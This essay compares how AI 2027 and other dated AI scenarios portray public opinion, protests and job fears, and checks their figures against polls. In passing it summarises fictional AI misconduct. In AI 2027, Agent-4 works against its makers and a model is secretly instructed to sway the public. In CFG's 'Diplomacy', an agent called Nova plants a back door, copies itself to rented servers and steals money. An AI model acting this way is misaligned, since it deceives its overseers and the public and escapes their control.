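# How AI Scenarios Depict Public Opinion and Mass Reaction

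## What AI 2027 says about the public

A narrative forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how a technology may develop, offered as a prediction and not only as fiction. Several groups have written such stories about artificial intelligence (AI), usually covering the years in which AI systems match and then overtake people at most mental work. The stories are mostly about companies, governments and the AI systems, but they also claim that ordinary people will dislike AI companies, worry about their jobs and protest, and that leaders will mostly press on regardless. Polls and news reports make many of these claims fairly easy to check, and easier than guesses about what happens inside a company's laboratory.

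*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed of these stories. It starts in mid-2025 and follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American firm leads the field. During 2027 OpenBrain hands its research over to its own models, and their work causes a rapid rise in AI capability, known as an intelligence explosion. A Chinese rival steals one of the models and stays a few months behind. The story has two endings, which depend on whether a committee of company and government representatives decides in October 2027 to slow down. In the race ending, the committee carries on, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company retreats to a safer design, and humans, or at least a small number of them, stay in charge.

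### How the authors built the story

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2021 he published a shorter forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like". According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* in Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, and he broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Alexander, a blogger, who rewrote the drafts to make them more readable.

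*AI 2027* was written forwards, by asking at each point what would happen next until the story reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the process began again. According to the web edition, the scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. The published research supplements cover computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, security and the goals of AI systems, but not public opinion. The story gives approval ratings and the size of the protest without showing how they were derived, so a reader can compare them with real events but cannot check the reasoning behind them.

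A story has to give each event one date, which readers easily take for the writer's central expectation even when it isn't. In an invented example, a forecaster puts a 10% chance on some milestone arriving before 2027, 18% on 2027, 14% on 2028 and 10% on 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027, but the median, the point with equal chances on either side, falls in 2029. A scenario that follows the mode will place events earlier than the median when the forecaster sees a long tail of late arrivals. *AI 2027* added a note to its web edition in November 2025 to clear up this confusion, explaining that 2027 had been its modal year for artificial general intelligence and that its medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone the story places in early 2027, was 2030.

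A modal story can mislead in a second way, which matters more for its depiction of the public. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that writing down the most likely outcome at every step leaves too few strange events. He gave the example of a shock with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome would never include the shock, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland and his coauthors tried to correct for this, but he thinks they probably did not go far enough. Accidents, scandals and leaks are shocks of this kind, and they tend to move opinion quickly. Real public opinion could therefore change more abruptly than it does in the story, even if the story has the underlying trend right.

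Lifland said in the same interview that the authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI systems turn against their makers and how far the government gets involved. They filled in the smaller details knowing that each was improbable. A crowd of exactly 10,000 is surely one of those details, so a crowd of 4,000 or 40,000 would hardly count against the forecast, but it would count against the forecast if the public came to love AI companies.

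### From 2025 to the leak

Comparing AI 2027 with the real world is easier if we separate net approval, salience, mobilisation, fear of job loss, and the influence of all four on decisions. Net approval is the percentage of people who approve of something minus the percentage who disapprove. Salience is how high an issue ranks among people's concerns, whatever their opinion of it. Someone may detest AI companies and still care far more about rent. Mobilisation is action people take because of their opinions, such as marches, strikes, local campaigns or lawsuits. AI 2027 gives figures for approval, salience and mobilisation, but on fear of job loss it says only that many people have it.

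In AI 2027, the public is mostly amused by AI agents in mid-2025. Companies advertise the agents as personal assistants but struggle to find users, and people share stories online about the tasks the agents bungle. Most customers won't let an agent buy anything without asking first. The more important models, which write code and do research, improve out of public view.

In AI 2027's account of late 2026, few people still expect the excitement about AI to pass, though they disagree about how important AI will be. The stock market has risen 30% that year. AI has taken some jobs and created others, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. Many people fear that the next models will take their jobs, and 10,000 of them protest against AI in Washington. That is about three in every 100,000 Americans, and no politician or company in the story reacts. A later footnote mentions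 further protests on the news in 2027, by people worried about their jobs, but the Washington protest is the only one whose size the scenario gives.

In January 2027, OpenBrain decides to keep its newest model to itself. Only about 200 employees and 50 officials, plus the Chinese spies among them, know what the model can do. From then on, the public reacts to products that lag behind the models in the laboratory. In May, most academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because they have no access to the newest models and partly because the truth sounds like science fiction. The job losses that might have alerted people have not happened yet, because the company has not released its best systems.

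AI 2027 gives its first poll figure for July 2027, when OpenBrain announces that it has reached artificial general intelligence and sells a cheaper version of its best model. Companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers, and people see AI as a plot by big technology companies to take their jobs. Of the public, 25% approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, for a net approval of −35%. In the same month, 10% of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI a close friend. The two figures are compatible because one concerns a company and the other a product, and the 10% could all come from the quarter of the population that approves. The −35% is a rating of OpenBrain rather than of AI in general, and a poll about "artificial intelligence", or about whether people enjoy using a chatbot, would measure something else.

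Politicians first show signs of noticing public opinion in August. The White House understands that AI is deeply unpopular, and OpenBrain's rating is falling towards −40%. (AI 2027 calls this rating net favourability in a footnote, but used net approval a month before. Pollsters often treat the two as separate questions, with approval referring to a company's conduct and favourability to a general impression of it.) Officials also believe that they will lose to China if they stop, so they placate voters with job training and unemployment insurance, point to the booming stock market, and put the rest of their effort into winning the race.

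In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo with evidence that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. The newspaper also reports that the system can help make biological weapons and could automate most white-collar jobs. The public was already suspicious, and the report sets off a backlash, which Chinese and Russian propaganda bots encourage. Congress issues subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain's executives and members of its safety team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say stopping AI is their top priority. Twenty per cent of Americans now name AI as the country's most important problem.

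Economic hardship hardly explains the timing of the public reaction in October. AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new jobs. Unemployment has risen by only 1% in twelve months and remains within its historic range. People have already disliked OpenBrain for months, but in October they learn new information, and the subject comes to matter more to them as a result.

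The government then sets up the Oversight Committee, the joint body that will make the story's central decision, and tells the public that it has brought an out-of-control company under supervision. AI 2027 gives voters only part of the credit, since the White House was already nervous about the speed of progress and the power of a single private firm. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after the company's employees protest, which has more effect than the protest in Washington the year before.

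In AI 2027, public hostility rises early and steadily, public attention comes late, and policy changes only after a leak. A poll that found AI companies unpopular while few people named AI as a leading problem would therefore fit the scenario's summer of 2027 very well, but it would be little help in predicting whether the autumn backlash would follow.

### The public in the two endings

The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The public has lived through the same events in both, and the votes differ only because two members change sides. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fear that the system is misaligned. In the race ending the same outrage is not enough, because the company's leaders persuade themselves that a few quick fixes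 have dealt with the danger. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. Their main forecast is therefore that public anger on this scale does not stop the leading company, though they think it could.

In the race ending, the public plays almost no part after the vote to continue. In November 2027 China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and the race goes on. By the holidays the public mood is optimistic. The economy is growing fast, politics has become friendlier, and people discount new warnings about AI disasters because earlier ones never came true. In 2028 OpenBrain releases a superintelligent model to everyone. People lose their jobs, but the government, on the AI's advice, looks after them so well that they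 are happy to go. In 2029 most of those who are still scared or unhappy choose the entertainment on offer over posting angry messages that nobody heeds. AI 2027 gives no further approval figure in this branch and does not mention the 2028 presidential election.

The public plays a larger part in the slowdown ending. The President and OpenBrain's chief executive promise to take safety seriously, but this calms nobody. Some people want to shut AI off, some want to race faster, and others blame the government for the whole situation. Even so, opinion moves further against AI. When the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem, AI is the top answer for the first time, again at 20%. The question is open-ended, so people name whatever comes to mind and AI competes with all their other worries. Congress passes payments for displaced workers, modeled on those from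 the COVID-19 pandemic.

By February 2028 job losses are accelerating, and populists on both left and right demand stricter controls. In March, as the primaries begin, AI is voters' top concern and most of them want it to stop. OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%, up some twenty points from the previous August, even though the subject matters more to people than ever. AI 2027 does not explain the recovery, but the public may give the company some credit for having slowed down. The Vice President, who is running for president and trailing badly, drops the administration's record of pushing AI forward and campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence. Every candidate promises a safety net for people who lose their jobs, toughness towards OpenBrain's leaders, and victory in the race with China. Voters in this scenario change what politicians say and spend,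 but work on more capable systems continues.

The committee's members could use their AI to decide the election, but they give both parties equal access to it. They do this partly out of principle and partly because they expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly to anything else.

Public opinion of AI improves in the summer. In May the government releases a superhuman model to the public, secretly instructed to improve people's feelings about AI. In July the United States and China agree to a treaty that delights both populations, and Americans feel hopeful about AI for the first time in years. By September the Vice President leads by five points. When people at town halls ask who controls the AI systems, he mentions a group of security experts without giving details, and most are satisfied. He wins easily in November. The only mass movement in the story that succeeds comes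 around 2030 in China, where pro-democracy protests grow into a bloodless coup that AI systems have been planning for years.

In both branches, the hostility that built up over 2026 and 2027 fades within about a year, while very capable AI systems are advising governments and talking to citizens. AI 2027 denies relying on superpersuasion, an ability of AI to change people's minds far more effectively than the best human persuaders. An appendix argues that the race ending would still be plausible if the AI were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That may be true of its influence on officials, but it is harder to accept for the public, since even the suspicious "mellow out" after long conversations with the AI, and the government in the slowdown branch deploys its model partly to have this effect. Prosperity also reduces the hostility, and the story gives no way to tell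 by how much.

These later figures deserve less weight than the earlier ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and think the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. The slowdown ending is also a conditional forecast, because they wrote it to show the most likely way for humans to keep control, starting from the same fork. The −20% for March 2028 is a guess about a world in which the committee has already voted to slow down.

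### Two clocks

AI 2027 can be compared with the world by calendar date or by capability. The first method checks whether the events it describes for a given month happened. The second finds how far along the story's path AI has come, then compares the real public with the public in the story at that point. This requires an estimate of how fast reality is moving relative to the story, and its authors have published two.

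The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Results varied widely by measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The best model in mid-2025 scored 74.5% on a standard coding test, below the predicted 85%. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up. One of the graders, in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, also attributed the low score more to this revision than to slow growth.

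The latest grading, from August 2026, is more favourable. The AI Futures Project estimates that reality is moving at roughly 70–90% of the story's speed. However, the Chinese government has shown no sign of merging its companies' AI projects, which the group had expected by mid-2026. The group says its biggest predictive error was about how much AI would matter to the public. It adds that AI does seem to matter much more to people than it did a year earlier, and wonders whether it chose the wrong survey to measure this.

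*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* sorts each of the scenario's predictions into one of six classes, from "confirmed" to "not yet testable", and gives evidence on both sides. The tracker is not affiliated with the scenario's team but uses the team's own grading as one of its reference points, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

The table converts the story dates of the main figures into capability dates. The scenario came out in April 2025, so each conversion divides the number of months from then to the event by the pace of progress relative to the scenario's. The leak, for example, happens in October 2027, 30 months after April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 30 months become 40, and the leak moves to August 2028. In the table, "late 2026" means November.

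| Date in the story | What the authors depict | Measure | Same point at 75% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest in Washington | Mobilisation | May 2027 |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain at −35% (25% approve, 60% disapprove, 15% unsure) | Net approval | April 2028 |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain falling towards −40% | Net approval | May 2028 |
| October 2027 | 20% name AI the most important problem | Salience | August 2028 |
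| March 2028 (slowdown ending) | OpenBrain at around −20% | Net approval | Early 2029 |

Whether a prediction in AI 2027 counts as a miss can depend on whether it is judged by calendar date or by AI capability. By the calendar, the Washington protest is due in early December 2026, and its absence would count as a miss. By capability, AI has advanced at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, so the world has only reached the story's June to October 2026 and the protest is not yet due. The choice also matters when something happens earlier than predicted. If an AI company had a net approval of −35% today, AI 2027 would have placed that rating seven months too late by the calendar and about sixteen months too late by capability.

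Whether the calendar or the slower capability clock suits the public depends on whether people react mainly to the most advanced systems. In the story, the public does not know about those systems until October 2027. Before then, it resents the products it can see and the job losses it expects. Revenue is probably a better guide than the speed of laboratory research to how far AI has entered ordinary life, and revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast in the first grading. This suggests that the calendar is the fairer test for approval and for fear of job loss. The capability clock is more useful for the events after the leak, which depend on a system like Agent-4 existing.

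In AI 2027, the leak comes a year before the presidential election, which leaves time for a treaty, a superhuman model instructed to cheer people up, and a recovery in the polls. Because the election date is fixed, slower AI progress would bring the leak and the backlash closer to the vote. At 75% of the story's pace, they would arrive in August 2028, about ten weeks before the election, and the government would not have the same time to respond. At 70%, they would arrive at about the time of the vote.

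## How other scenarios depict the public

Several AI scenarios besides AI 2027 follow a dated timeline and include the public. In some, people barely notice what is happening to them, while in others they blockade company offices or help bring about an international agreement. The scenarios were written for different purposes, so counting how many include a backlash doesn't by itself show how likely one is.

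Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) came out more than a year before ChatGPT and gave his best guess for each year from 2022 to 2026. Yitzi's *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (2025), a forum post published days after AI 2027, keeps most of that scenario's technical assumptions but changes the politics. Yitzi does not consider it the most likely path. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios with two endings each, so that policymakers can test their plans against very different futures. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is a memo by the investment firm Citrini Research, written as if in June 2028, which Citrini calls a scenario, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a newer AI Futures Project story that is openly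 a wish list, in which the United States makes only good decisions and other countries behave as they normally would.

Only the 2021 story is a forecast in the way AI 2027 is. The rest are more useful for showing what their writers think could anger people and what they think that anger could change.

| Scenario | What people know and feel | What they do | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
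| *What 2026 looks like* | They believe what their part of the internet promotes | Mostly conform | None, as governments are gridlocked |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | They distrust AI but underestimate it | Protest, while using the products | Help to bring about a limit on one company's chips |
| CFG, "Decentralised mayhem" | Hacking by freely available models outrages them | Protest in major capitals | A ban on publishing large models |
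| CFG, "Diplomacy" | They learn that a model escaped, and are afraid | Press governments; millions avoid AI | Limits on release, while internal work continues |
| CFG, "Arms race" | They suspect secret state projects | Demand transparency | Little |
| CFG, "Take-off" | They see models that are months out of date; a near-disaster enrages them | Protest | New biosecurity rules, but no slowdown |
| Citrini Research | They see jobs vanish and AI founders grow rich | Blockade two companies for three weeks | None by June 2028 |
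| Plan A | Trusted AI advisers explain where policies lead | Vote for a national dividend | None on the slowdown, which leaders agree on first |

### Opinion as something AI produces

In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, the public doesn't rise up against AI, largely because AI is already shaping its opinions. From 2024, Russia and other states use language models to produce propaganda cheaply. Political campaigns poll random people to find which content moves them towards a given view, then train models to produce more of it. Recommendation systems learn to steer users away from saying anything that a censor would remove in the next 48 hours. Chatbots get part of their reward for talking people into better views. A bipartisan movement objects to all this, but Russia divides it by setting people who fear censorship against people who fear foreign interference.

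By 2026 the internet in the story has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one of them and adopt its opinions without noticing. This is partly because models that censor and persuade are expensive to build, so smaller firms use those of a company like Google and accept its slant. Western politicians come from the same environment, and their governments can hardly act. Some workers have lost their jobs to automation, but the story treats this as an ordinary effect of new technology and mentions no protests by them.

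Kokotajlo began to doubt this part of the forecast after ChatGPT came out, when he added a comment saying he was a bit less worried about AI propaganda than before, though he wasn't sure why. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten listed the propaganda prediction among the few misses in a forecast that it said had otherwise done remarkably well. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, which had happened on a smaller scale than he had feared.

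He was less sure why. He had usually answered that governments, parties and companies were slow to adopt the technology, but he told Collier this might not be true. He also suggested that he had extrapolated from the politics of 2021. Technology companies then seemed to lean left and moderate discussion accordingly, so he expected them to automate moderation and their opponents to build separate networks. Instead, many companies backed away from moderation, and some sided with Donald Trump. Separate networks such as Truth Social and Bluesky did appear, but their creation didn't depend on AI.

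Another reason, Collier said, is that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers to many political questions because they learn from similar texts, and attempts to tilt them have had limited success. Kokotajlo replied that a competent attempt would be too subtle for outsiders to notice, although he doubted that any company was making one. He still thinks the effect of AI propaganda could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing. No one can test the hidden part of his forecast while the uncertainty is that wide, but the visible part, the division of the internet and the population into four groups, did not come true.

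This missed prediction is somewhat relevant to AI 2027, where people also grow calmer while they talk to AI systems. It shows that Kokotajlo has once before expected AI to reshape mass opinion sooner than it did. But the systems in AI 2027 are far more capable than any in the 2021 story, so the earlier error doesn't show that the later prediction is wrong.

Other writers have made similar assumptions about more advanced systems. In the gentler ending of CFG's "Take-off", superintelligent models steady public debate and promote policies that prevent unrest, while their makers' immersive entertainment distracts people from politics. Plan A reverses the 2021 story. Voters, politicians and journalists have reason to trust AI forecasters, which explain what each policy would lead to and so restore the political will that Washington lacks. Voters respond to the loss of white-collar work with a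 "citizen's dividend", which according to Astral Codex Ten starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The AI Futures Project assumes from the start that America will act sensibly, so Plan A is not evidence of how real voters would use such advice.

### What makes people angry

Citrini Research gives the fullest account of anger over lost jobs. In its scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI, which improves and lets them lay off more. The dismissed workers spend less, which puts pressure on companies that sell to consumers to automate as well. Recessions usually end because cheaper credit or the need to restock eventually revives demand, but Citrini's downturn doesn't correct itself this way because AI keeps improving.

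The job losses do unusual damage because they fall on people who spend a lot. In the memo, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. Well-paid workers live on savings for two or three quarters before they cut back, so official figures lag behind what people already know from friends. One of Citrini's characters, a product manager on $180,000, loses her job and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, competing with people who already did that work.

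"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is set in June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The public hates the AI companies almost as much as it hated the bankers after the 2008 crash. In May, a movement called Occupy Silicon Valley blocked the entrances to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks, and the blockade drew more coverage than the unemployment figures that prompted it. In AI 2027, by contrast, people dislike OpenBrain because they expect job losses, well before unemployment has risen much.

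Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo contributed to a market dip that week, possibly the first caused in part by a self-published work of fiction. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, answered that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. If Citadel is right about the economics, the unemployment that leads people to protest in the memo would not occur. The memo's political claim, that people who lose good jobs to AI will blame the AI companies, could still be correct.

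CFG's scenarios more often start a backlash with an accident or an attack. In "Diplomacy", an AI agent called Nova goes on sale in September 2027, and people are already more afraid than impressed when its maker discloses a breach. A user had told Nova to make money quickly. It found a back door that it had planted months earlier, copied itself to rented servers and took about $140,000, mostly through scams. The sum is tiny, but the breach makes AI safety a leading diplomatic issue within weeks. A research paper the year before had described a model that nearly copied itself out of a company, but it alarmed only specialists and didn't reach politicians. In CFG's account, people react more to a story they can follow than to new information.

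The harm is larger in "Decentralised mayhem". A research collective strips the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download, and hackers use the altered versions in ransomware attacks on shops, logistics networks and town governments. The public blames the whole industry, because few people distinguish the company that published the model from its more secretive competitors. In "Take-off", terrorists use a freely available model to design a virus, which they release at an airport. A lockdown contains the outbreak, but a few travellers die. The public, which had been enthralled by the first such models two years earlier, is now furious.

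In Yitzi's scenario, the public has many smaller grievances. A cheap video generator turns the film industry and much of the press against AI, and gamers resent AI companies for taking their graphics chips. Later, after a recession, people blame AI for mass job losses and credit politicians with the recovery. Yet almost everyone who protests in late 2025 already uses the products, and hardly anyone outside the technology world thinks much about AI, because the economy is collapsing. As in the summer of 2027 in AI 2027, the public is hostile to AI but more concerned about something else, which here is a depression.

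In some scenarios useful products cause resentment, but in CFG's "Big AI" public scepticism fades in 2026 as agents take over shopping and scheduling, and a growing minority become attached to AI companions. In the darker of its two endings, protests still break out in 2028 among people left behind by automation. Average approval and the number of protesters can both rise if the gains and losses go to different people.

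### What the protests achieve

No popular movement stops AI research by itself in these scenarios. In CFG's "Arms race", the United States and China run secret military projects, and protesters in several countries demand to know about them. Congress holds hearings, but officials and company heads disclose very little, and the projects continue. Protesters in "Take-off" get wastewater monitoring, ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings and stricter control of biology laboratories. These measures deal with the virus, and by 2030 AI systems are running entire organisations.

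Government moves slowly in Citrini's story too. In June 2028, two bills are under discussion. The Transition Economy Act would pay displaced workers, partly from a tax on the computing power used to run AI, and the Shared AI Prosperity Act would give the public a share in the returns. The right calls the payments Marxist and warns that the tax would give China the lead. The left suspects that the large AI companies are writing the tax to suit themselves, and fiscal hawks object to the deficit, which has grown because federal revenue is 12% below the official projection. The blockaders have attention and public sympathy, but neither bill has passed when the memo ends, about four months before a presidential election. The memo therefore doesn't show whether voters would break the deadlock.

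Governments restrict AI in several of the stories, sometimes with little prompting from the public. Public anger contributes to the restrictions in three of them but is never the only cause. In Yitzi's timeline, the president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may keep, and Yitzi attributes the order partly to a groundswell of anti-AI feeling. But China has also just invaded Taiwan, engineers there have destroyed the world's most important chip factory, and other industries need the remaining chips. Earlier that year, people had called for federal action over AI video, but technology companies' connections in government were enough to prevent it. Replacement factories will take more than four years to build, so the shortage would slow AI even without public opposition. Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, summarized it as a story about wrecked chip production and didn't mention the public.

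In "Decentralised mayhem", the United States, the European Union and China all ban the publication of models above a certain size. The ban follows both protests and an attack that compromises thousands of American servers and costs billions to contain, and CFG doesn't separate the two causes. The ban doesn't remove models already in circulation. Small firms end up paying AI companies for protection against them, so public anger at the whole industry has, in effect, helped to create a new market for some AI companies.

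Public pressure is most influential in "Diplomacy". After the Nova breach, the American president asks companies to pause new deployments and governments pool money for safety research, but work on more capable systems resumes within months. People who refuse to use AI grow from a small group into a movement of millions, with their own tech-free gatherings and human-only businesses, and begin to influence European policy. In 2029 the most cautious American company announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release and asks for a halt to development, but the United States and China agree only to restrict releases. Voters would see fewer new products, while the companies would keep building more powerful systems internally.

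"Diplomacy" assumes that public concern will drive governments to act just as they are becoming more willing to cooperate. Because CFG lists this as a starting assumption, the scenario isn't evidence that public pressure works. It shows what might follow if the assumption were true.

### Why the most likely story leaves unrest out

AI 2027 has a protest in Washington and a backlash after the leak, but no unrest serious enough to delay the technology for years. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained the omission in a reply to Yitzi, who had combined a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public protest. They supposed that each of these has a 30% chance. A modal story would then omit all three, as with Lifland's monthly shocks, though at least one would probably happen. They gave this as part of the reason their median date for advanced AI is later than their modal date.

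If unrest, a crash and a war each have a 30% chance and are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7³, or about 34%. That quiet outcome is the most likely single combination. By comparison, unrest without a crash or a war has a chance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%, and all three together have a chance of 0.3³, or 2.7%. A forecaster who must pick one combination should pick the quiet one, although the chance of at least one shock is about 66%.

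The shocks are probably not independent, however. A war over Taiwan could crash the market, and a crash could put people out of work and onto the streets. In an invented example, there is a 25% chance of a bad period in which each shock has a 75% chance of happening, and otherwise each has a 15% chance. Each shock still has a 30% chance overall:

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.30

Because the shocks now tend to occur together, the chance of at least one shock falls from 66% to about 54%, and the chance of all three rises from 2.7% to about 11%. If the shocks were perfectly correlated, both figures would be 30%.

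| | Independent | Linked by a bad period | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 34% | 46% | 70% |
| At least one | 66% | 54% | 30% |
| All three | 2.7% | 11% | 30% |
| Unrest, if the market has crashed | 30% | 53% | 100% |

The last row matters most for someone writing a story. When the shocks are independent, a crash is no reason to add unrest. In the linked example, unrest becomes more likely than not once the market has crashed, so a writer who included the crash and then followed the most likely path would have to include the unrest too. Correlation makes a story without shocks more likely, but it also means more shocks if any occur. Yitzi's timeline, which has several disasters, is therefore less far-fetched than the 2.7% suggests.

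One shock could also make another less likely. In Yitzi's timeline, the depression keeps most people from thinking about AI, and a crash that bankrupted AI companies might remove some of the reasons for protesting against them. If no two of the shocks could happen together, the chance of at least one would rise to 90%. The 30% figures are only illustrative. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not say how much unrest would count, or over what period.

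Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects a backlash to grow as AI becomes more important and, along with other obstacles, to slow progress. On this view, unrest is a consequence of AI, so its probability should rise as the scenario unfolds and may pass 50%, at which point even a modal scenario would have to include it. Kokotajlo and colleagues agree that the effect is real, but reply that most of the development in their scenario takes only about a year and happens out of public view, before the new systems have spread through society.

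Leicht had anticipated this reply. He argues that companies can't keep developing AI in private, because investors and governments will want to see successful products before they commit ever larger sums. Kokotajlo and colleagues think private demonstrations would satisfy investors for a year, and point out that Safe Superintelligence was valued at $30 billion without ever having made a product. That is decent evidence about investors, but not much of a guide to the public, which already has plenty of AI to react to. Kokotajlo told Collier that billions of people now talk to chatbots, while his 2021 story had predicted hundreds of millions. A backlash against those products could reduce the companies' income or lead to new rules before anyone outside knew what the unreleased models could do.

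## Disapproval of AI companies, and the case that people will warm to them

AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a rating of −35%, and very few real polls measure quite the same thing. Some pollsters ask about AI as a technology, some about the industry and the people who run it, and others about a single company or its chatbot. The best evidence concerns the technology, and so do most headlines about AI's unpopularity.

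### Opinion of the technology

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has tracked opinion of AI since 2021. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table's figures come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* and leave out the few people who did not answer.

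| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In Pew Research Center surveys, concern about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, while ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, was making AI familiar to ordinary people. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. On this measure, nearly all the increase came well before AI 2027 was published in April 2025.

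Pew's question doesn't show how strongly people feel, though. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is furious now would give the same answer both times. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI safety laws, uses a finer scale, from "mostly excited" to "mostly concerned". Its *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports that 25% of 1,228 people surveyed online in January 2025 were excited about AI and 50% were concerned. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 18% of 1,007 likely voters were excited and 56% were concerned in June 2026. The share who were "mostly concerned" rose from 24% to 34%, while the share who were "somewhat concerned" fell a little. The later question mentioned "the risks" of AI, unlike the earlier one, which may account for part of the rise.

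Polls on whether people view AI favourably also show a decline. Global Strategy Group's *AI Insights 2024* (2024) found that 43% of voters viewed AI favourably and 40% unfavourably, about the same as the year before. By August 2025, 44% of American adults thought AI was generally a bad thing and 35% a good thing, according to Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings in that poll.

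These pollsters used different wordings and samples, so the fall from +3 to −20 may not be as steep as it looks. Quinnipiac University's figures are easier to compare because they come from the same pollster a year apart. Financial Radars' *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety* reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% the year before.

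Pew's steady level of concern about AI is compatible with AI's falling favourability in other polls. In 2024, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, yet its favourability was roughly even, so some of the worried people must have had a good opinion of it, or at least not a bad one. The number of worried people has hardly changed since then, but more of them now seem to dislike AI.

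### Who has turned against AI

Pew's total held steady, but the two American parties moved in opposite directions. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025. Democrats grew more worried over the same period, leaving the parties nearly level, at 50% and 51%. The AI Policy Institute's two polls suggest that Democrats have since become much more hostile than Republicans. The table combines the "mostly" and "somewhat" answers.

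| | January 2025: excited | Concerned | Net | June 2026: excited | Concerned | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 50% | −25 | 18% | 56% | −38 |
| Democrats | 26% | 48% | −22 | 14% | 61% | −47 |
| Independents | 22% | 50% | −28 | 17% | 55% | −38 |
| Republicans | 25% | 53% | −28 | 23% | 52% | −29 |

Democrats moved by 25 points and Republicans by one. Each group has only a few hundred people, but sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce a change as large as the Democrats'.

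Ratings of companies have also split by party. In the annual ranking of corporate reputations that Axios (2026) publishes with the pollster Harris, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Axios notes that the presidency changed parties in between. If people now judge AI companies partly by the politicians they associate with those companies, a new president could shift the ratings again without any change in AI. Still, neither party has come to support AI. Even among Republicans, about half are concerned about it and fewer than a quarter are excited.

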